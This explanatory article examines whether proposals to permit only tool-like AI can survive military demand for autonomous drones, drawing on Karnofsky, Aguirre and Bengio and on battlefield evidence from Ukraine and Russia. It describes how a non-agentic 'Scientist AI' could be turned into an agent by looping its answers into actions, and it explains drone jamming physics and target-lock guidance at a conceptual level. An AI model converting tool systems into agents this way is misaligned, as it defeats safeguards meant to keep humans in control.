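# How military demand for autonomy in weapons and cyber operations tests tool-only limits on AI

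## Tool-only limits on AI and what autonomy means in a weapon

Tool-only limits are proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that would permit systems people direct as tools and forbid systems that pursue goals on their own or that combine such independence with general ability. Most supporters worry that software that can plan and act across many fields better than people can could escape human control. They also think the world can have most of the benefits of AI without building such software.

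Armed forces have long used machines that act alone. Guided missiles that steer themselves after launch have been in service for decades, and since the early 1990s Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that can find and destroy radars without an operator's help. Military demand for autonomy is growing. In June 2026 President Trump directed the US armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

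A rule that allows only AI tools conflicts with military demand for machines that act alone, but less than it first appears to. Proposals for such rules differ on whether autonomy by itself is the problem, and "autonomous" has a narrower meaning in weapons policy than in the debate about AI.

### What the proposals would forbid

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the word "tool" to this debate in a 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, which uses Google Maps as its example. Google Maps plans routes far better than its users can, but it has no "utility", meaning a score that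 it acts to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent could plan the route in exactly the same way, but it would then drive the route itself.

Karnofsky also distinguished a tool from a confined agent. A powerful agent that answers questions from inside a locked computer still has aims that its keepers must contain, whereas a tool has no aims. Karnofsky was criticising a research programme and did not propose a rule for weapons or anything else. A rule based on the objection would allow software to recommend actions but only people to take them.

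Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor with ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, drafted something like a law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and locates the danger in systems that combine all three. By Aguirre's definitions, a system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best.

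Aguirre would impose an outright ban only on exceeding a cap on computing power. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second, until an international agreement lifted the cap. Below the cap, a system strong in all three properties would need a government's approval before training. Before release, its developer would have to present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, that guarantees a bound on the risk of major harm. The system would also need an off-switch that nobody can remove, and the developer would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved it was at fault. Aguirre hopes that companies will respond by not building full AGI until they can show that they control it, so the scheme in effect bans full AGI unless developers meet a very demanding standard.

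Systems without the full triple combination remain lawful and carry lighter duties. A developer can avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, or passive. Aguirre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow and is therefore subject only to the rules that already govern it.

Aguirre worries about military uses of AI but proposes no specific rule for them. His list of harms from AGI includes an arms race in AI-powered weapons, command systems and cyberweapons. It also includes a commander whose AI works so much faster than any staff officer that the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Yet in his discussion of national security, he asks only that any AI in weaponry or command systems be trustworthy and secure, and he adds that current AI is neither. This is in some tension with his account of a good tool, in which people stay closely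 involved and do not delegate key decisions, and the makers of any system that acts alone can estimate its chance of failure and justify the estimate. A weapon that picks its own targets could be permitted under Aguirre's legal tiers, even though it would hardly fit his description of a tool.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the most cited researchers in AI, has proposed a technical design rather than a law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories and weighting each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. The system keeps no memory between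 queries and has no preferred outcome.

Bengio and colleagues base the design on what they call the pillars of agency: intelligence, the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it; affordances, the range of actions open to the system; and goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another, such as a chess program's preference for winning. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goals and, for redundancy, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities.

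The proposal itself forbids nothing, though its authors want laws and treaties alongside it. They also leave room for agents with limited ability. They write that people might safely operate a narrow agent, such as one for autonomous driving, if its limits keep the risk of losing control small enough. But they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

Their paper discusses military use mainly as a way the design could fail. Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action and feeding back the result. Bengio and colleagues name military advantage as a motive for doing this. They also expect military competition between countries to favour more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only remedy. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the related argument that competition turns tools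 into agents in any case. More constructively, Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Because a weapon is meant to harm its target, its guardrail would instead need to estimate the probability of hitting anything else.

### An autonomy ban and a combination ban

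These proposals yield two kinds of limit. An autonomy ban forbids any system, however simple, from acting without a person's direction. Karnofsky's distinction would become an autonomy ban if it were made a rule. A combination ban forbids autonomy only in systems that are also general and highly capable. Aguirre's scheme is a combination ban, and the reasoning of Bengio and colleagues about narrow agents suggests a similar limit.

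A crew can use a radar-homing missile with or without choosing the specific radar it will hit. A sensor in the missile's nose measures the direction of the radio waves a radar gives off, and the missile keeps turning towards their source until it hits. The crew can detect an enemy radar, decide to destroy that one, and fire. The crew can also send the weapon to an area to attack whatever radar it detects there, which is how the Harpy works.

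What an autonomy ban prohibits depends on how strictly one reads it. If a person must direct every step, the ban would outlaw both the Harpy and a missile fired at a known radar, because nobody steers the missile after launch. It would also outlaw a large share of the world's guided missiles, so no major military would sign it. If a person must choose the target but need not steer, the ban would allow the missile fired at a known radar but still outlaw the Harpy.

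A combination ban permits both. On Aguirre's tests, the Harpy has considerable autonomy and almost no generality. If its sensor recognises radars as well as a human specialist does, its intelligence might also count as strong. Its developer would then have to register it, submit to independent audits and present a safety case, but the weapon would still be lawful. The Harpy might not count as AI at all, since Aguirre reserves the term for systems that learn from data, and a sensor that checks signals against a fixed list is ordinary software. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the weapon has a goal of sorts and the means to act on it, but too little intelligence to pose the kind of danger they have in mind.

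That is the right result if the fear is that people lose control of powerful AI, because a radar seeker will not deceive its makers or copy itself to another computer. But many opponents of autonomous weapons have other concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Their reasons include accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, and the rules of war that require attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion. A weapon without general intelligence could still destroy a civilian airport's radar. A government that fully adopted a combination ban would still have to address all of these concerns.

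The boundary of "narrow" is also less firm than the missile example suggests. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally a narrow task, yet a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough. He adds that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. A radar is easy to recognise because it broadcasts, but a tank under trees, near a farm with a tractor, is much harder. An army that wants fewer mistakes with such targets may well use more general models, and the more general the model, the closer the weapon comes to what a combination ban forbids.

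### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the human in the loop

The most widely used definitions of weapon autonomy come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons subject to a special review. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further human input, where "engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service classes some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target, even though the missile then attacks it without further input.

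A second set of terms describes the same categories by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack, which corresponds roughly to a semi-autonomous weapon. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

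These definitions depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is, so they classify machines differently from a combination ban. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the Harpy, a design from the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. A far more capable AI model is not one if it studies a battlefield and proposes targets for an officer to approve. Supporters of a combination ban would worry about the model and ignore the Harpy. Just Security finds it unclear where the Pentagon's categories would put what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff.

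Even for ordinary weapons, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is unclear, partly because an operator may select a group of targets. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a case described in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking what the commander selected. A semi-autonomous weapon therefore comes closer to an autonomous one as the permitted group widens and the delay grows, even if its software stays the same.

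The same weapon can also fall into different classes depending on how it is used. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator must decide whether the drone attacks a possible target it has identified. Used this way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it has the abilities of an autonomous one. Outsiders cannot easily tell which mode a force has used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. A ban on autonomy that depends on how a force uses its drones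 would lead to similar disputes.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

Asking which of a weapon's functions are autonomous, rather than whether the weapon is, avoids much of the confusion. An attack involves at least four functions, each of which a person or a machine can perform: navigating to the area, finding possible targets, selecting one of them, and striking it. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government similarly wrote that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system".

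| Function | Missile fired at a radar the crew has chosen | Harpy sent to search for radars | Altius, as Anduril's chief executive described its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Finding | Crew | Machine | Machine |
| Selecting | Crew | Machine | Machine proposes, operator decides |
| Striking | Machine | Machine | Machine, after the operator agrees |

In all three weapons, a machine navigates and carries out the final strike, which few people object to. The arguments are about target selection, which the Pentagon uses to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A ban on autonomy therefore has to specify which function it reserves for humans. If that function is target selection, the ban covers autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them but still allows homing missiles.

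People can also exercise judgement before any of the four functions begins. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. For example, a crew exercises a good deal of judgement if it launches a Harpy over a battlefield where only the enemy operates radars, but very little if it launches one near a busy airport.

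A person can also formally keep the selecting function but lose it in practice. An operator who approves a machine's proposals every few seconds, with no time or information to check them, is by definition in the loop, but closely resembles Aguirre's commander clicking "yes, go ahead". A system remains a tool only while its user has a real chance to refuse its proposals, as Karnofsky's driver has when looking at the map and choosing another road.

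### Lost links, lack of time, too many machines

Three pressures push armed forces to hand these functions over.

Official documents cite lost communication links more readily than any other reason for autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service says lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used where communications are poor or absent. A human in the loop needs a working connection to approve an attack, and a human on the loop needs one to stop it. If jamming blocks the signal, or an underwater drone dives too deep for radio, the weapon can only abandon the attack or continue without help. How much autonomy it needs to continue depends on when the link fails. If the operator has already selected the target, the weapon only has to steer and strike, which it can do with onboard guidance for the last part of the flight, and it remains semi-autonomous. If the link fails earlier,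 the weapon must also find and select the target.

Lack of time can prevent human approval even when the communications link works perfectly. If a ship's sensors detect an incoming missile 14 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. An officer who needs ten seconds to understand the situation and five to decide can approve one defensive shot, but not five in a row against five missiles. The officer can still supervise the system to some extent, because stopping a mistaken shot takes less thought than approving every correct one. Supervision fails when the exchange ends before a person can understand what is happening, as it can in an attack on a computer network.

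The number of machines also limits human control, even with good communication links and slow targets. If each drone needs a decision every five minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, one operator can serve at most ten drones, and only by working without pause on requests that arrive evenly. In a real attack, requests bunch together. An army that buys thousands of drones must then train hundreds of operators, or let one person command a group while software divides the work. Finding, sorting and coordinating are automated first. Commanders can keep selecting targets themselves for longer, but large numbers make that hard too.

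All three pressures work against an autonomy ban. None of them alone obviously requires generality, because software that guides a drone through its last seconds or aims an interceptor can do that job well without being able to do anything else. Generality is more likely to be needed for jobs without fixed bounds, such as working through an unfamiliar computer network or combining reports from many sources to plan an attack by hundreds of machines. In those jobs, a military need could also conflict with a combination ban.

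## Strike drones that finish an attack after the radio link is jammed

Russia's war against Ukraine gives the best evidence of how much autonomy a drone needs when it loses its radio link. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. People steer most of these drones by radio, and each army jams the other's signals. CSIS calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness the drones share. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course.

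The usual remedy for jamming is software that steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has chosen the target. Some newer Russian drones also choose the object they hit. Jamming explains the need for steering software well, but it is a rather poor explanation for letting the drone choose its target.

### Why the link fails near the target

The commonest attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose pilot steers by watching live video from a camera in its nose. The drone's receiver takes in whatever radio energy arrives on its channel. A jammer fills that channel with noise, and it works once the noise at the receiver is sufficiently stronger than the pilot's commands. In free space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so:

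jamming ÷ control signal = (jammer power ÷ operator's transmitter power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Defenders tend to put jammers next to whatever they want to protect. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, their signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway between them. By the time the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the jammer is 20 times closer and its noise is 400 times stronger than the pilot's commands.

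The pilot's side can counter jamming with a stronger transmitter, an antenna that concentrates its power on the drone, or a radio that hops between frequencies so that the jammer has to spread its noise. But the noise reaching the drone quadruples each time its distance from the jammer halves. If the radio can tolerate noise 100 times stronger than the signal, the link lasts until the drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer. To keep the link until 500 metres, the radio must tolerate four times as much noise, and until 250 metres, 16 times as much.

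Even without jamming, a drone often loses its radio link as it descends to attack, because hills, trees or buildings come between it and the pilot. Satellite links can fail too. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, says the Hornet strike drone can lose its Starlink satellite connection to its operator in a sharp turn or a steep dive. His account appears in 24 Канал's *Українські дрони можуть працювати за умов глушіння зв'язку та роботи РЕБ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Business Insider.

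A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the last 500 metres to its target in about 17 seconds. If the pilot has already found the target when jamming cuts the link, the drone needs only enough autonomy to steer itself for those 17 seconds.

### What a guidance module does

Ukrainian companies sell this ability as an add-on that fits many kinds of drone. It is a small computer with software, sometimes with its own camera. The pilot flies by hand, finds a target in the video and marks it. The software then looks for the marked patch in each new frame, as the patch shifts and grows. If the patch moves left in the picture, the drone turns left. The camera and the computer are both on board, so the steering continues when the radio link is lost.

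Zhluktenko says a large share of modern Ukrainian drones have this target lock, and 24 Канал names the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, as one module that provides it. Zhluktenko also says the drones are not yet fully autonomous weapons, because the operator makes the final choice of target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes the same division of work, in which pilots still fly the drones manually while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch.

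Finishing an attack without the radio link doesn't take much intelligence. Software can follow a patch of pixels without recognising it as a tank, although recognising the tank helps it keep the lock when the vehicle turns or passes behind a tree. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that Ukrainian firms deliberately train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when conditions at the front change.

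A drone with target lock is semi-autonomous, and tool-only limits apply to it in the same way as to a missile fired at a radar the crew has chosen. Only a ban on autonomy that required a person to direct every step would outlaw it.

But the time between the pilot's decision and the strike is growing. In the same study, CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise and lock on to a target has risen from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 67 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. In that time a crew can surrender or a civilian car can pull up alongside, and if the link has gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack. An army could shorten the delay by telling its pilots to lock on as late as the jamming allows.

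### Hit rates, cost and numbers

The most quoted results come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation, including the self-steered final approach, raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that an attack can then take one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two sets of figures are roughly consistent, since one hit takes on average between six and seven drones at a hit rate of 15 per cent and 1.3 drones at 75 per cent.

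These numbers call for some caution because CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to quote good results. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of the same pilots attacking the same kinds of target under the same jamming. CSIS also says the drones are not very precise, and Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target.

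Still, the module would be worth buying even if the gain were much smaller. If a drone costs C, the module costs m, and the hit rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent, the module lowers the cost per hit as long as (C + m) ÷ 0.75 is less than C ÷ 0.15, or m is less than 4C. With the least favourable ends of the CSIS ranges, 20 per cent without the module and 70 per cent with it, the limit is 2.5C, so even a module that costs as much as the drone would lower the cost per hit. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, and so does the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that Ukrainian experts have found in Russian drones, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

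The modules also shorten training. CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying took many hours of practice. Shorter training would be useful to an army short of people even without jamming.

In 2024, by CSIS's count, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the trade publication Breaking Defense (2025) that the actual total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Breaking Defense wrote that this would easily multiply Ukraine's killing power by twelve, which looks too high. If half of a fixed number of drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, the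 average is 45 per cent, three times the old rate. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached the million, but Zhluktenko's remark in August 2026 that a large share of its drones now have target lock suggests that the modules have spread far beyond 0.5 per cent.

As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, outsiders cannot be sure how much the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, does by itself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* quotes a Lancet operator who said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But it also describes a reported Lancet strike on a Ukrainian naval drone in which Ukrainian specialists thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

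### From holding a course to choosing a target

Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, which matters most to drones that fly long distances. One fix involves no AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia’s cheap Molniya drone is getting surprisingly simple upgrades*, reports that a $2 compass can keep the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of cheap materials such as plywood, on course without satellite signals. But over 40 kilometres, a two-degree heading error puts a drone 1.4 kilometres off course, even without wind.

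Stored images of the ground can correct a drone's navigational drift. The Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov has warned that the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed long-range drone, can navigate this way, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, October 2026). In systems of this kind, the computer compares the camera's view with the stored images to work out the drone's position and correct its course. Some cruise missiles have done much the same since the Cold War, and Ukrainian drones do it too. In the "Spider's Web" raid on Russian airbases in June 2025, drones that lost their signal kept to a programmed route and struck targets that people had set in advance, according to 24 Канал.

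Image navigation gives the drone its position. A person has still chosen the place it will hit, even if nobody can intervene for hours.

On 1 July 2026, InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) carried a report from Beskrestnov that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had attacked a Ukrainian site. He called it "a bad sign" and expected enemy drones to become fully autonomous in navigation, search and attack. Five days later, a similar drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people.

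Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from the New York Times investigation of that strike. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the drones and read the unencrypted contents of one, which held terrain images for keeping to the route and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would pick its final target by itself, probably a propane tank. The drone never reached the station; The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and blew up.

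Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones with the same computer inside, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its own, and the missing antenna is hard to explain unless nobody was steering. The evidence for that is strong, but the evidence about what the software was looking for rests on the Ukrainian reading of its code.

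The Molniya is the first case in which the machine, rather than a person, selects the object to be hit, though how much it selects is debatable. The operator chose the petrol station, and the tanks at one station might well count as a specific target group under US policy. On that reading, the drone was semi-autonomous and the headlines overstate the change. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, but a cruise missile has no human in the loop after launch either. The drone differs in that it aims at a category of object. A missile hits the wrong place if its coordinates are wrong, while a drone that looks for propane tanks may hit any propane tank it comes across. It is not clear whether the Molniya's software would have ignored one on the way.

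The V2U, another Russian drone, is a much clearer case of autonomy. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but enough computing power to run perception and decision-making software. CSIS concludes in its report on Russia that the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon. It flies through jammed areas, selects targets independently, and uses visual markings to keep in formation with other V2Us. Beskrestnov says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

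| Drone | Who chooses the destination | Who chooses the object it hits | Can anyone stop it near the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with target lock | Pilot, during the flight | Pilot, on the video | Only while the link lasts |
| Geran with image navigation | Planner, before launch | Planner, before launch | Only if it also carries a radio link |
| Molniya without an antenna | Planner, before launch | Machine, at the chosen site | No |
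| V2U | Launch crew, as a general area | Machine | No |

Like the Harpy, the V2U would violate any autonomy ban but not a combination ban. Its software learns from data, so it counts as AI under Aguirre's definition, but it is narrow. CSIS attributes Russia's progress to "narrowly defined machine learning functions" built into drones, not to a breakthrough in frontier AI.

Ukraine has been moving the same way. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that its forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-held Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones with a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a much earlier trial, near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024.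 If that is true, it contradicts CSIS's finding in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The drone would also be another weapon, like the Altius, whose class depends on how a soldier sets it. An inspector can see when a drone has no antenna, but finding one reveals very little, since the same drone may carry software that selects targets without it.

### Does jamming force armies to give up the choice of target?

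Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have both widely used fibre-optic drones, which defeat jamming at short range and keep the pilot in full control. The drone unrolls a hair-thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel along the cable as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The picture usually stays clear until impact, even when the drone drops behind a hill, and the pilot can call off the attack at the last second.

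The cable has drawbacks. Typical spools hold 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre, and though longer ones exist, a drone that must fly hundreds of kilometres cannot use one. Ten kilometres of cable and its spool weigh about a kilogram, so a small drone must carry that much less explosive or battery. The cable can snag on trees and power lines, or snap if the drone turns hard. The enemy can also follow it back towards the launch site. Each drone still needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, so fibre does not solve the problem of having more drones than people to fly them.

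Within those limits, though, a drone controlled over fibre can finish an attack despite jamming without even the 17 seconds of self-steering. Armies buy guidance modules because they are lighter than a spool of fibre, work at longer range, and make a mediocre pilot good enough. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that autonomous functions also let one operator control more systems at once. That reason to want autonomy would remain even if the enemy stopped jamming.

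At longer range, an army can bring the operator's signal closer with a mesh network, in which each drone passes on signals for the others. If a relay with the same power as the jammer flies 2 kilometres from the attacking drone, and the jammer is 500 metres away, the noise is 16 times stronger than the signal instead of 400 times, which a good radio can survive. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian attack drones that carry cameras and use mesh networks to make precise strikes on Kyiv. Relays use up aircraft, and the defender can shoot them down. Russia builds them anyway, which suggests that its commanders still value a person at the controls when they can have one.

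Jamming makes machine target selection necessary in only a fairly narrow set of cases. The link must fail before anyone has found the target, and the target must be able to move, because a planner can mark a fixed target on a map or satellite image before launch. Fibre-optic cables and relays must be unable to keep the operator connected to the drone. The army must also be unwilling to wait for a better chance. A column of lorries moving 100 kilometres behind the front might meet all these conditions. An army that will not let a machine choose must then leave the lorries alone or find them by other means, which could put it at a serious disadvantage over a long war.

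Petrol stations do not meet the conditions because they do not move. A Geran with stored images can fly to one, and a planner could add a picture of a particular tank so that the software would look only for that tank. The drone would need no antenna and would be just as hard to jam. The known attacks on petrol stations by V2Us and antenna-less Molniyas are therefore poor evidence that jamming left Russia no choice. They look more like trials, because petrol stations are easy to find and contain objects with a standard shape, and Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

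Beskrestnov makes the opposite case in his interview with Gwara Media. He says it is a matter of time before Russia's Shaheds use neural networks to identify targets. He expects jamming to spread over the whole of Russia, as it has over Ukraine, until satellite navigation is impossible in both countries and Ukraine's own long-range drones need another way to navigate. His forecast is probably right, and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that Russia has already unveiled a drone, the Geran-4, that detects and strikes targets on its own. But his argument about jamming concerns navigation, and image matching solves that problem without requiring the drone to select its own targets. Jamming makes target recognition easier to add more than it makes it necessary, because a drone that already has the camera and computer for image matching mostly needs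 new software.

### Decoys and wrong targets

Part of the case against letting the software choose the target is military. Both armies put out dummy guns and vehicles to draw fire. With target lock, the pilot chooses the target, and if a dummy fools the pilot, the software will follow it until the drone hits. A drone like the V2U chooses its own target, so a dummy only has to fool the software, and no one is watching who might notice, for example, that a tank has left no tracks in the mud.

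CSIS is more optimistic, saying in a 2025 study that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. That may hold for decoys the developers already know, since a model can pick up small differences in shape that a tired pilot misses on a grainy screen. But the same study lists camouflaged targets among the things AI has trouble tracking, and says that recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy adapts. A small model trained on last month's decoys may do badly against new ones. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the communications director of The Fourth Law, one of the makers, discusses whether dummies can mislead AI guidance.

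A drone also makes more mistakes when it searches for targets than when it follows one a pilot has marked. In a hypothetical area with 5 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, software might recognise 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the civilian ones. On average it would flag 4.5 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be wrong, even though it classifies about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. The same problem arises wherever targets are rare. A pilot who marks a vehicle first removes most of this error, because the software then only has to stay on one object. Near the front, the wrong targets would include the army's own vehicles, and Russia and Ukraine both still use many of the same Soviet designs.

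The drone in Zaporizhzhia failed in a different way. Its software may have been able to recognise a propane tank, but the drone could not get past a building. Narrow software can be good at its one task and still be unable to handle obstacles on the way to the target. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, although CSIS's report on Russia also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U. A pilot might have steered round the building, but the people at the petrol station would still have been in danger because a person had decided to attack it.

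Valle thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. This seems right for most attacks near the front, because a drone without a link cannot report what it saw, switch to a better target or spare a vehicle that turns out to be friendly, and target lock already provides most of the gain in accuracy. Valle's view is less convincing for a side that cares little about hitting the wrong thing. CSIS notes that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties, and a cheap drone can be worth launching against a city even if it often misses.

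McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. So far, the great majority of strike drones still attack targets that a pilot has picked out. A rule that reserved that choice for people would hinder either army little in the last 500 metres, but it would hinder them more against moving targets far behind the front, where neither a cable nor a reliable relay can reach.

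## Interceptor drones and automated air defence

In Ukraine, the drive to automate air defence began with the cost of missiles, although air defence crews also have less time to think than almost anyone else in a war. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Geran, or Shahed, drone, which costs tens of thousands of dollars. A missile that can shoot one down often costs hundreds of thousands, and a Patriot missile costs millions. Ukrainian forces hit more than 35,000 Shahed-type drones between January and late October 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Using one $300,000 missile on each drone would have cost over $10 billion, and missile makers could not have supplied that many.

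Ukraine's solution is the interceptor drone, a small, fast machine that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys another drone by ramming it or exploding beside it. Once interceptors had made the defence affordable, Russia put jet engines on its drones, which gave defenders less time to act. The evidence so far suggests that this speed makes automatic steering close to essential in some attacks and early detection very valuable, but that it has not yet forced people to stop choosing the targets. Many people nonetheless conclude that machines will have to take over the decision to fire.

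### From radar track to collision

An engagement begins when a radar or microphone detects a drone. Software merges reports from several sensors into a track, a running estimate of the drone's position, speed and heading. Someone then has to judge whether the drone is hostile and which weapon to use against it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* describes an operator who makes this choice in seconds while saving scarce weapons for the worst threats.

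The next step is cueing, or telling a particular crew where to look. We Are The Mighty, an American military website, describes an interceptor system that covers 40 kilometres but whose drone can fly only 15. Commanders make up the difference by spreading launch crews along the likely approaches and cueing them from networked radars, so each crew guards a small part of the sky. If the radar data arrive late or the target turns, the interceptor may run out of battery before reaching it.

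The crew launches the interceptor, and a pilot flies it by video towards the point where it should meet the target. The pilot can be far away. United24 Media reports that in the first confirmed kill of a Geran-4, Russia's newer jet drone, in early May 2026, operators guided a Sting interceptor from a secure location, using a system with a range of tens or even hundreds of kilometres. Once the target appears on camera, the pilot either steers into it by hand or marks it and leaves the last stretch to terminal guidance, as a strike-drone pilot does.

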